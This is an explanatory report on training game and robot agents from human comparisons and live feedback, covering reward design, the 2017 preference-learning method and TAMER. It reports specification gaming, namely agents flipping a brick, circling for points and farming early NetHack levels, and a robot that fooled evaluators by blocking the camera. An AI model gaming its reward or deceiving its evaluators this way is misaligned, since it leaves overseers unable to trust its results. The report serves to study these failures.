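# Teaching reinforcement-learning agents through human preferences, coaching and demonstration

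## Why some behaviours are hard to write as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game, a simulator or a robot's body, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. This is easy for chess, where the rule can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Nobody has a formula for a neatly folded shirt or a considerate lane change, although most people can tell a good one from a bad one at a glance.

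In one line of research in games and robotics, people compare recordings of the agent's attempts, approve or disapprove while it acts, show it the task, take over when it goes wrong, or arrange its practice. The agent learns from this instead of, or alongside, a hand-written reward. Much of the work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They opened with the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which they found no clear way to express the goal as a function of a robot's sensors. The comparison method later became a standard part of training large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rest of this report covers only games and robots.

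### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (joint angles, the position of a brick, the pixels of a game screen), takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that picks the action from what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

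$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and distant rewards count almost in full when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows its current policy. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the average return if it first takes action $a$ in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better taking it is, on average, than following the policy from the same state.

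Suppose a laundry robot is holding a clean shirt. It can drop the shirt into the basket for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or fold it for a reward of 0 and lay it in the basket at the next step for a reward of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, dropping has a return of 1 and folding has a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If the current policy chooses each action with equal probability, the state has a value of 1.4. Folding then has an advantage of +0.4 and dropping has an advantage of −0.4, so training shifts the policy towards folding. Once the robot folds every time, the state has a value of 1.8 and the advantage of folding is zero, although its return is still 1.8. If $\gamma$ were below 0.5, dropping would have the higher return, and a perfectly trained robot would drop the shirt without folding it.

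### How a written reward goes wrong

The most common fault in a written reward is leaving something out. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Part of their reward was for grasping, which they defined as the brick being at least 3 cm above the table, since only a gripped brick could be that high. In one version they tried while designing the reward, they measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down, even if the brick isn't lifted. A fuller rule would also require the top face to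 be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are obvious after watching the flip but easy to miss beforehand, because a person who pictures a stacked brick pictures all of its properties together and has no reason to list them.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats incomplete rewards as a daily practical issue for engineers. In its example, a drone earns reward for covering users on the ground. Because the reward doesn't account for the battery, the drone hovers near the users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

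A designer can also reward something that only tends to accompany the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players assume the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The OpenAI team used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well a boat raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

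A designer could not spot the fault from the rule "points for targets" alone. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, point out that the agent would probably not have gone round in circles if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. A designer therefore has to consider the reward together with everything the environment makes possible, which is a great deal in any sizeable game.

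Even a proxy that closely matches the true reward may be unsafe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. It proves that, across all policies that may choose their actions at random, any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable, unless one of them is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The result is weaker for smaller sets of policies, where useful safe proxies do exist. The proof also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may never come near them. Whether it does depends partly on the strength of the learning algorithm. As Krakovna and colleagues observe, a poor algorithm may miss a loophole that a very good one finds, so a slightly wrong reward that worked well for years can fail after an upgrade.

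Other rewards describe the goal correctly but are earned too rarely for an agent to learn from them. In the Lego task, the plain reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. The arm has nine joints to control and 7.5 seconds per attempt, and it begins by moving at random. Popov and colleagues found that it made no progress on the full task, because every attempt scored 0 and so no attempt looked better than any other. The dungeon game NetHack is a more extreme example. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back up. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are too rare to learn from. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's score, which rewards them more often but is a bad proxy for winning. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters, with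 no attempt to go deeper.

### Saying what the goal is, and helping the agent get there

These two problems are easy to confuse because the agent looks silly in both cases. An omission or a bad proxy makes the wrong behaviour score highest, whereas with a sparse reward the right behaviour scores highest but the agent never finds it.

In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) built a classroom demonstration small enough to analyse exactly. An agent crosses a grid of 25 squares between opposite corners. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step before that. The shortest route takes eight steps, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ its return is 6.38. Two pits lie nearer the start, and falling into one ends the episode. The reward for falling into a pit is normally −10, but Jueng asked what happens when a careless designer makes it positive.

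With a pit reward of 5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs because it kept falling in before it could discover anything better. The best policy under this edited reward still goes to the goal, since a pit is four steps away and the route there has a return of about 4.0, compared with 6.38 for the route to the goal. Jueng admits to having first misread the result as an agent exploiting a bad reward. The pit becomes the best destination only when its reward exceeds 7.774. With a pit reward of 20, the route to the pit has a return of 16.86, and the agent again went there in all ten runs.

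The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ. At 5, the designer should help the agent explore. At 20, more exploration would only make the agent reach the pit more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward.

Jueng could settle the matter because a computer can work out the best policy for 25 squares. Nobody can do that for a robot arm, so designers need a cruder check, which is whether the behaviour they intended scores higher than what the agent is doing. CoastRunners fails this check because, according to OpenAI, the lagoon loop scored higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way. Helping the agent explore would therefore not have made it race.

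The usual remedy for a sparse reward is to add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. This can cause the other problem, because an added reward counts towards the return like any other. Shaping rewards led to the flipped brick and to another failure in the same project, in which the arm would not stack the brick it was holding because stacking it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Krakovna and colleagues also class the CoastRunners targets as shaping rewards, but according to OpenAI's account, nobody had added them to guide the agent. They were the game's ordinary score, which the team had taken for the goal.

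Some kinds of help don't change the reward. Popov and colleagues went back to the plain stacking reward and changed where the attempts began. Starting some of them with the brick already in the gripper was not enough. When they started them at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, the agent learned to stack reliably in every run within a million steps, less than an hour of practice for 16 simulated robots. This method requires a person or an earlier program that can already do the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles. In the classical arrangement it describes, extra signals may speed up learning, while the original task reward remains the measure of success.

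### What a person can supply

The case for bringing people in rests on an asymmetry. It is often easier to see whether an outcome is right than to define it in advance, and in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) the team describe even a backflip as simple to judge and challenging to specify. The obvious scheme, in which a person watches everything and hands out the reward, is too expensive. Christiano and colleagues note that such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. People have to give less than that, and researchers have tried several things they might give:

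- For a comparison, a person watches two clips and picks the better one, so they need to recognise progress when they see it but need not be able to do the task.
- Evaluative feedback is live approval or disapproval, and the person has to follow the action closely enough to react while it is still clear what they are reacting to.
- To give a demonstration, someone must be able to perform the task, often by steering the robot's own arms from a distance.
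- A correction requires a person to notice that an attempt is going wrong, take control in time, and know how to recover from there.
- Whoever sets the order of practice tasks must know which of them are easier and which prepare for the others.
- Spoken instruction depends on being able to put the next step into words that the agent can connect to its own movements.

The signals differ in whether they help convey the goal or guide the agent towards it. Task order guides the agent without changing the goal. A comparison mainly conveys the goal, but it can also give some guidance. Even when no clip shows a stacked brick, a person can prefer the clip in which the gripper comes closer to the brick. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a reason why human comparisons sometimes trained an agent better than the true reward did.

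Demonstrations can give an agent both behaviour to copy and evidence about the reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes learning from comparisons as a search for a person's hidden reward function, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from the person's actions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines the two sources, with demonstrations available from the start and comparisons arriving while the agent trains. According to the 2019 survey, that project used each demonstration twice. The agent copied it to get a starting policy, and the researchers also entered it in the comparisons, assuming that the human's play was always better than the agent's.

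## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

The case for comparing clips is strongest when a task is hard to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people who have seen a backflip can tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

Learning a reward also reduces the amount of behaviour people have to judge. In the Atari experiments, each agent trained for 50 million steps. A person who took three seconds to judge each step would need nearly five years of continuous work. The researchers instead collected about 5,500 comparisons per game, or one for roughly every 9,000 steps. They used these to train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts a reward for any step, including those nobody has looked at. The reward model then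 scored the whole of training. This method works only if the network generalises from the clips people saw to behaviour they didn't see.

In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) add that the system separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. Once there is a reward model, a designer can train the agent with whichever ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm suits the task. People also see new clips throughout training, so they can vote against any bad habit they notice the agent picking up.

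Versions of the paper's abstract differ on how much of the agent's experience people had to look at. The published paper says "less than 1%", while the abstract on the conference website and DeepMind's announcement say "about 0.1%". The experiments support the larger figure. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of 50 million. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes, or about 1.1 percent of the 70 hours of experience OpenAI report. "Less than 1%" is therefore the better figure to cite, though it is approximate.

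### Earlier work on preferences

Researchers had been training agents on preferences for several years before 2017. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a first method in 2011 and followed it with *APRIL* (2012), in which the agent demonstrates, an expert ranks the demonstrations, and the agent chooses what to show next to keep the number of rankings low. Christiano and colleagues describe their 2017 algorithm as the same basic approach. The main difference for the people giving feedback was that Akrour's experts judged whole attempts rather than short clips, which Christiano's team estimated takes about ten times as much human time per answer.

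Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced the comparison of short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their learner showed an expert two short runs that began in the same state and inferred a hidden target policy from the expert's answers. They tested it on four benchmark problems but, according to Christiano and colleagues, never with answers from real people. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz surveyed the field in 2013. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* sorts this early work by what was learned from the preferences. Wilson's group learned a policy directly, Fürnkranz's group learned a model of the preferences, and Akrour and Wirth, in later papers, learned a reward function.

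The 2017 paper applied the last of these approaches to much harder tasks, using deep neural networks. It also dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state, because it is hard to reset a complicated simulator to a chosen moment. This makes the comparisons harder to interpret, since one clip may look better only because the agent started in a better position. The team therefore told people to judge only what happened within the clip and to ignore how the agent had reached its starting position.

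### The training loop

The algorithm maintains a policy and a reward model, both of them neural networks. Three processes update them:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total of the predicted rewards.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses the better one.
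3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent doesn't stop while a person decides. Clips pass from the first process to the second, answers from the second to the third, and the updated reward model from the third back to the first.

The agent's reward therefore keeps changing. A movement that earns a high reward now may earn less after a few hundred more answers. For this reason the team chose policy-gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards in other research. These methods repeatedly make actions with a positive advantage a little more likely. The team used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in each update, and the team worried that it would explore too little as the reward changed, so they adjusted its entropy bonus, a small extra reward for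 keeping the choice of actions varied. Otherwise they kept settings already known to work with ordinary rewards.

The judges, mostly contractors, saw two clips side by side, each lasting one to two seconds, and could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded pairs that people couldn't compare. The basic instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and answers took three to five seconds on average. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because a short clip often makes little sense to somebody who has never played.

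### From a choice to a reward

A person's answer is just "this one", and the agent needs a number for every step. Christiano and colleagues bridge the gap by assuming that the person's choice depends on the total reward in each clip, with some randomness. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

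$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), which uses the same set-up, calls it a widely used approximate model of human data. How well it describes what people mean by their choices is disputed.

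Suppose the reward model predicts a total of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then $P = e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 7.389/10.107 = 0.731$. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because $P$ depends only on the difference between the totals. $P$ is 0.5 when the totals are equal and 0.881 when they are 3 and 1.

The team then made an allowance for mistakes. Under the plain formula, the chance that a person picks the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. Real people press the wrong key now and then however obvious the answer is. So the algorithm assumes that 10 percent of answers are random, with each clip equally likely:

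$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

In the example, 0.731 becomes 0.708.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In this example, the loss is $-\ln 0.708 = 0.345$ if the person picks the first clip and $-\ln 0.292 = 1.231$ if they pick the second. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the sum of these losses over the recorded comparisons, which raises the predicted total reward of clips people chose and lowers that of clips they rejected. Unexpected answers have more effect. Here, the gradient of the loss with respect to the two totals is about 2.4 times as large when the person picks the second clip as when they pick the first.

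The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is very confident. If the totals are 10 for the first clip and 0 for the second, a vote for the second has a loss of 10 under the plain formula and 3 with the allowance. With the allowance, that vote barely changes the totals, so a single mistaken vote does little damage. The drawback is that a model that is confidently wrong about a pair also learns very little from a correct answer.

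The comparisons don't show which moment in a clip led people to choose it, so the model has to infer this from many overlapping examples. If people keep choosing Pong clips in which the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, the loss falls when the network gives a high reward to the frames those clips have in common. The formula adds up the rewards at each step without discounting, which assumes that people don't care when in the clip something happens. Some of the instructions specified how to weigh the moments. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, contractors were told that being near for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

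### Three predictors and the choice of questions

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on its own random sample of the recorded comparisons, drawn with replacement, so a comparison could appear several times in a sample or not at all. The algorithm put the three networks' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the reward. For each network, it held back about 37 percent of the data to check for overfitting, and it adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the error on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error.

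The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the person's answer, and sent the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three networks give the first clip a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred. At least two of them must be badly off, so the ensemble will learn something from the answer. If all three give 0.5, the clips may be equally good, and asking about them would waste a question. The team call this method a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the agent, but left that to later work.

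They also asked more questions early on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. The rate of questions then fell to half its starting value after 2 million steps and a quarter after 6 million. The early answers give the agent a usable reward from the start, and the later ones cover situations it reaches only once it is competent. In Atari, the reward model trained on 500 initial comparisons before the agent began learning, because an agent that spends its first hours following an untrained reward model may never recover.

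Before passing rewards to the agent, the algorithm shifted them to have an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, because adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and doesn't change which clip the model predicts a person will prefer. But it could change the agent's behaviour in a task where an attempt can end early, since a bonus for every step rewards the agent for prolonging the attempt.

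Errors in normalisation, a seemingly routine step, set Matthew Rahtz back by about two months when he rebuilt the system as a spare-time project. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes training runs that kept failing because he had normalised the rewards and pixel data incorrectly, even though the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences appeared fine throughout.

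### Robots and Atari games with the reward hidden

To measure how well the method worked, the team used tasks that already had a hand-written reward. They hid this reward from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons, and then used the reward to score the result. They compared agents trained on comparisons from people, agents trained on comparisons from a scripted teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

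Hiding the reward from the agent meant removing indirect clues to it. An episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, so the experimenters replaced such endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about like the rest of the reward. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

The first eight tasks used simulated robots and pendulums in the MuJoCo physics simulator. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight, though progress was less steady. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the scripted teacher's to equally efficient. Answering 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each takes between half an hour and an hour.

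With 1,400 scripted comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, since the scripted comparisons were based only on the true reward. The team suggests that the reward model also rewards whatever usually comes before a high reward, which gives the agent guidance that the true reward lacks. They add that the cause may be more mundane, such as differences in the scale of the rewards or in the entropy bonus. Rahtz noticed something similar in Pong, where his reward model seemed to give a small reward each time the agent hit the ball, although he had trained it on scripted comparisons based only on points.

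Human feedback clearly outperformed the scripted teacher's on one robot, a four-legged one called Ant. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which Ant was standing upright and to consider its speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Part of the gain therefore came from the instructions, which had contractors judge clips by a somewhat different standard from the scripted teacher's, one that turned out to be better for learning to walk.

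The instructions for the other robots were just as specific. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, contractors had to find the joint nearest the pointed end, prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and use its height to break ties. Those instructions are close to a reward function written in English. The experiments therefore show that an agent can use people's choices to recover a rule that someone has already worked out.

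The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons from a scripted teacher, agents matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, though they still improved a good deal. Agents trained on 5,500 human answers per game usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of scripted answers, or slightly worse, and often did about as well as those trained on 3,300 scripted answers. The team attributed the shortfall to mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace of work, which could concentrate the answers on a few situations.

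In Enduro, by contrast, human comparisons trained the agent better than the true reward did. The player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that drives at random almost never does, so even training on the true reward made little progress. A scripted teacher has the same problem, because it can only declare a tie when neither clip contains any reward. People tended to prefer the clip in which the car was making progress towards overtaking. Trained on their answers, A2C did better than the closely related algorithm A3C did on the true reward, and about as well as DQN, a different algorithm that handles the game better. Leike and colleagues describe the result as superhuman.

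The clear failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level. Scripted comparisons did eventually work, so the problem was probably with the human judging, and the team suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to watch. OpenAI says in its post that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks right, and mentions a robot that fooled its evaluators by putting its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

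Some accounts of the Atari results are more favorable than others. DeepMind's announcement says the system failed to work at all on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". The paper reports Breakout scores of 20, or 50 with enough labels, but in those runs a script answered the comparisons instead of people. An outside survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), calls the results with human preferences mixed, which seems fair for Atari.

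A more serious weakness is that every result with human answers comes from a single training run, whereas the scripted and true-reward results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for Atari. This matters because reinforcement learning can give very different results from one run to the next. Rahtz took a setting that had worked on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and ran it three more times, but only one of those runs succeeded. A single curve for Ant or Qbert could easily be the result of good or bad luck, and careful labelling would not reveal this. The human data also had irregularities: one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule on Hopper, and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short.

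### What happened when the team removed parts

The team then removed or changed one part of the method at a time and trained again, using scripted comparisons to make it practical to run each version several times.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked poorly. As the agent improves, it keeps reaching situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that kept the ball in play indefinitely without trying to score. The team concluded that people need to keep comparing clips while the agent learns.

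In some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Rahtz found the same in early experiments and gave it up. His published code also uses one network instead of three, asks questions at a constant rate and leaves out the allowance for random answers. Agents trained with it still learned Pong from scripted comparisons, and learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro from his own comparisons. This suggests that the core of the method is the loop and the Bradley-Terry loss, and that the rest is tuning, though his tasks were fewer and easier than the original ones, so the extra parts may still help.

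The team also tested whether to use comparisons at all. A scripted teacher can give the exact total reward of a clip, which contains far more information than which of two clips was better. But on the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict these totals did much worse than one trained on comparisons. This is probably because totals vary enormously in size, so the largest ones dominate training, whereas a model trained on comparisons only has to get the order right. In Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither version was consistently better. The team had originally chosen comparisons because they found it much easier to get consistent choices from people than consistent scores.

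On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons than clips to get the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame. Very short clips saved no time, because people needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer rose roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The team therefore looked for the shortest length at which this was true, which was one to two seconds.

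This trade-off isn't settled for every task. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for comparing single states, on the grounds that judgements of one video game frame can be easier to collect than judgements of a whole video and give a richer training signal. Its method also accepts comparisons of whole recordings, following the 2017 paper. It keeps the form of the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the predicted total reward with a measure of how likely the current policy is to take the actions in each recording, so the comparisons train the policy directly.

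By 2017, human time no longer cost far more than computing. Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari run at about $25 and the labour for 5,000 comparisons at about $36, assuming five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Saving labels would still matter for a task that only a surgeon could judge, unlike a game that anyone can learn in five minutes.

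### A backflip, one leg and a car that keeps level

The method is meant for tasks where nobody has a reward function, so the team also taught three behaviours that the standard benchmarks don't reward.

The best known is the backflip. Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again, from about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For contrast, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick and published it. In mathematical notation it is

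$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed at which the body rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $p$ measures how hard the motors are pushing in the direction the joints are already moving, and $v$ is the speed at which the robot slides backwards. Most of the reward comes from spinning. At the same spinning speed, and with the other terms at zero, a robot at a height of 1.5 earns only about 12 percent more than one at a height of 1. Nothing in the formula mentions landing.

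The robot trained on this hand-written reward can do a backflip, but OpenAI describe it as a lot less elegant than the one taught by comparisons. Landing neatly is hard to put into a formula, and a person watching clips will favour it without being told to. This is a weak experiment, though. The same group taught one robot and wrote the reward for the other, and the only evidence on elegance is a pair of animations. Two more hours of work on the formula might have produced an equally elegant backflip.

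For the second behaviour, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, again in under an hour. For the third, the team returned to Enduro and taught the car to stay level with the traffic instead of overtaking it, which took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The agent stayed almost exactly even with other cars for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it.

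Rahtz repeated the Enduro experiment with his own answers and got it to work in about two and a half hours, after setting a time limit so that the weather in the game wouldn't change. This is a valuable independent check with a human teacher. He noticed that his answers covered nearly every position the car could take on the track. The network may therefore have been matching each position to the nearest example it had seen instead of generalising, which it must do to save human effort. Pure memorisation is less plausible for a backflip, which has many more possible positions, but the 2017 experiments didn't test for it.

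The researchers themselves taught all three behaviours. They knew how the algorithm worked, had watched many agents learn, and could probably guess which early movements were worth encouraging. The contractors' results show that outsiders can supply useful comparisons for a goal someone has explained to them, but not that an outsider with their own goal could teach a backflip in an hour.

All the robots were also simulated. The 70 hours of experience that OpenAI reports for the backflip took place in a simulator running much faster than real time. A physical robot would need 70 actual hours, and it would fall often, so someone would have to pick it up and repair it.

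## Coaching an agent with live approval and disapproval

Learning the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time but 70 hours of simulated practice. Researchers working on live coaching want to reduce the practice time as well. In their methods, a person watches the agent act and presses one button for good and another for bad, and the agent changes its behaviour within seconds.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite animal training as evidence that signals as simple as approval and disapproval can teach complex behaviour. People have used such signals to train animals to guide the blind, find mines in the ocean and detect cancer. As with comparisons, the trainer doesn't need to be able to do the task.

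Coaching also works without a simulator. In the 2017 experiments, the agent practised in the background for about 10 million steps while people compared clips. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) objects that this takes very powerful hardware and a simulator, which a real-world robot may not have. A coached agent practises only while the trainer watches, so it has to learn from far fewer steps.

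### Why praise can't simply be the reward

The simplest design treats each button press as a reward and gives it to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 project that used this design, giving the agent 0.5 for approval and −0.5 for disapproval. The agent learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it wasn't.

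An ordinary algorithm maximises the discounted total of the trainer's rewards, which can favour behaviour the trainer doesn't want. Suppose a virtual dog is four steps from its bed. Its trainer gives +1 for each step towards the bed and nothing for a step away, and the session ends when the dog arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the bed has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44$. Stepping forward and back forever has a return of $1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + \dots = 5.26$, so the algorithm favours this over reaching the bed.

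Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The trainer could break it by giving −1 for each step away, which would reduce pacing's return to 0.53. But then the trainer has to check their own praise for loopholes, as a designer checks a written reward, while watching a moving dog. Many people would miss one. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier study found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore incorrect ones, as the trainer does here.

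People seem to mean their praise as a comment on what the learner has just done, not as a reward to accumulate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect a learner to try to maximise its rewards or to take each reward as a comment on the action it has just performed. People judged isolated actions in one experiment and taught a learner over time in the other. The results of both supported the second account. The same four researchers defended it at greater length in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

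### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already built an agent on this idea. TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

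Whenever the trainer presses a button, the algorithm compares the feedback with its prediction and adjusts $\hat H$ to reduce the difference. This is ordinary supervised learning. If the trainer does nothing, the algorithm makes no adjustment, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

TAMER ignores all later feedback, as if $\gamma$ were 0. In the example, it predicts 1 for a step towards the bed and 0 for a step away, so the dog walks to bed. If the laundry robot in the first section ignored later rewards in the same way, it would drop the shirt unfolded, because dropping it has the higher immediate reward. A trainer who knows that folding leads to more reward later can prevent this by praising folding now.

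This makes the trainer's job harder. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) say that far-sighted algorithms are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design, and that TAMER still did better than the best of them on many complex tasks. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) describes six experiments on the conditions that lead to the dog's loop, including how positive trainers' rewards generally are and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

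TAMER also needs no special method for exploring. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps disapproving until the agent predicts less approval for that action than for another, which it then tries. This works as long as the trainer knows about the better action.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks with people who knew nothing about the algorithm. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task couldn't program. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, with about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. TAMER's advantage was speed. By the third game, its agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the closest comparable algorithm cleared about 50 lines after 120 games. A genetic algorithm eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned almost nothing by game 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of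 the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

The second task was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. Nineteen people trained agents, which on average beat a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five episodes and then performed about as well as it did. Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of the conventional algorithm, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the better-tuned version.

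### Matching feedback to the right moment

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so it was clear which placement the trainer was judging. In Mountain Car, it acted every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can react, so it had taken several more actions by the time the trainer's feedback arrived.

TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent actions. The designer assumes a probability distribution $f$ for the trainer's delay. If an action began $t_1$ seconds before the press and ended $t_0$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

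$$c = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's reaction delay was equally likely to fall anywhere in a window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses the button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, since it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it falls partly inside the window and gets 25 percent. The two before that fall wholly inside and get 37.5 percent each. The trainer could have meant any of the three, but over many presses the intended one should collect the most credit.

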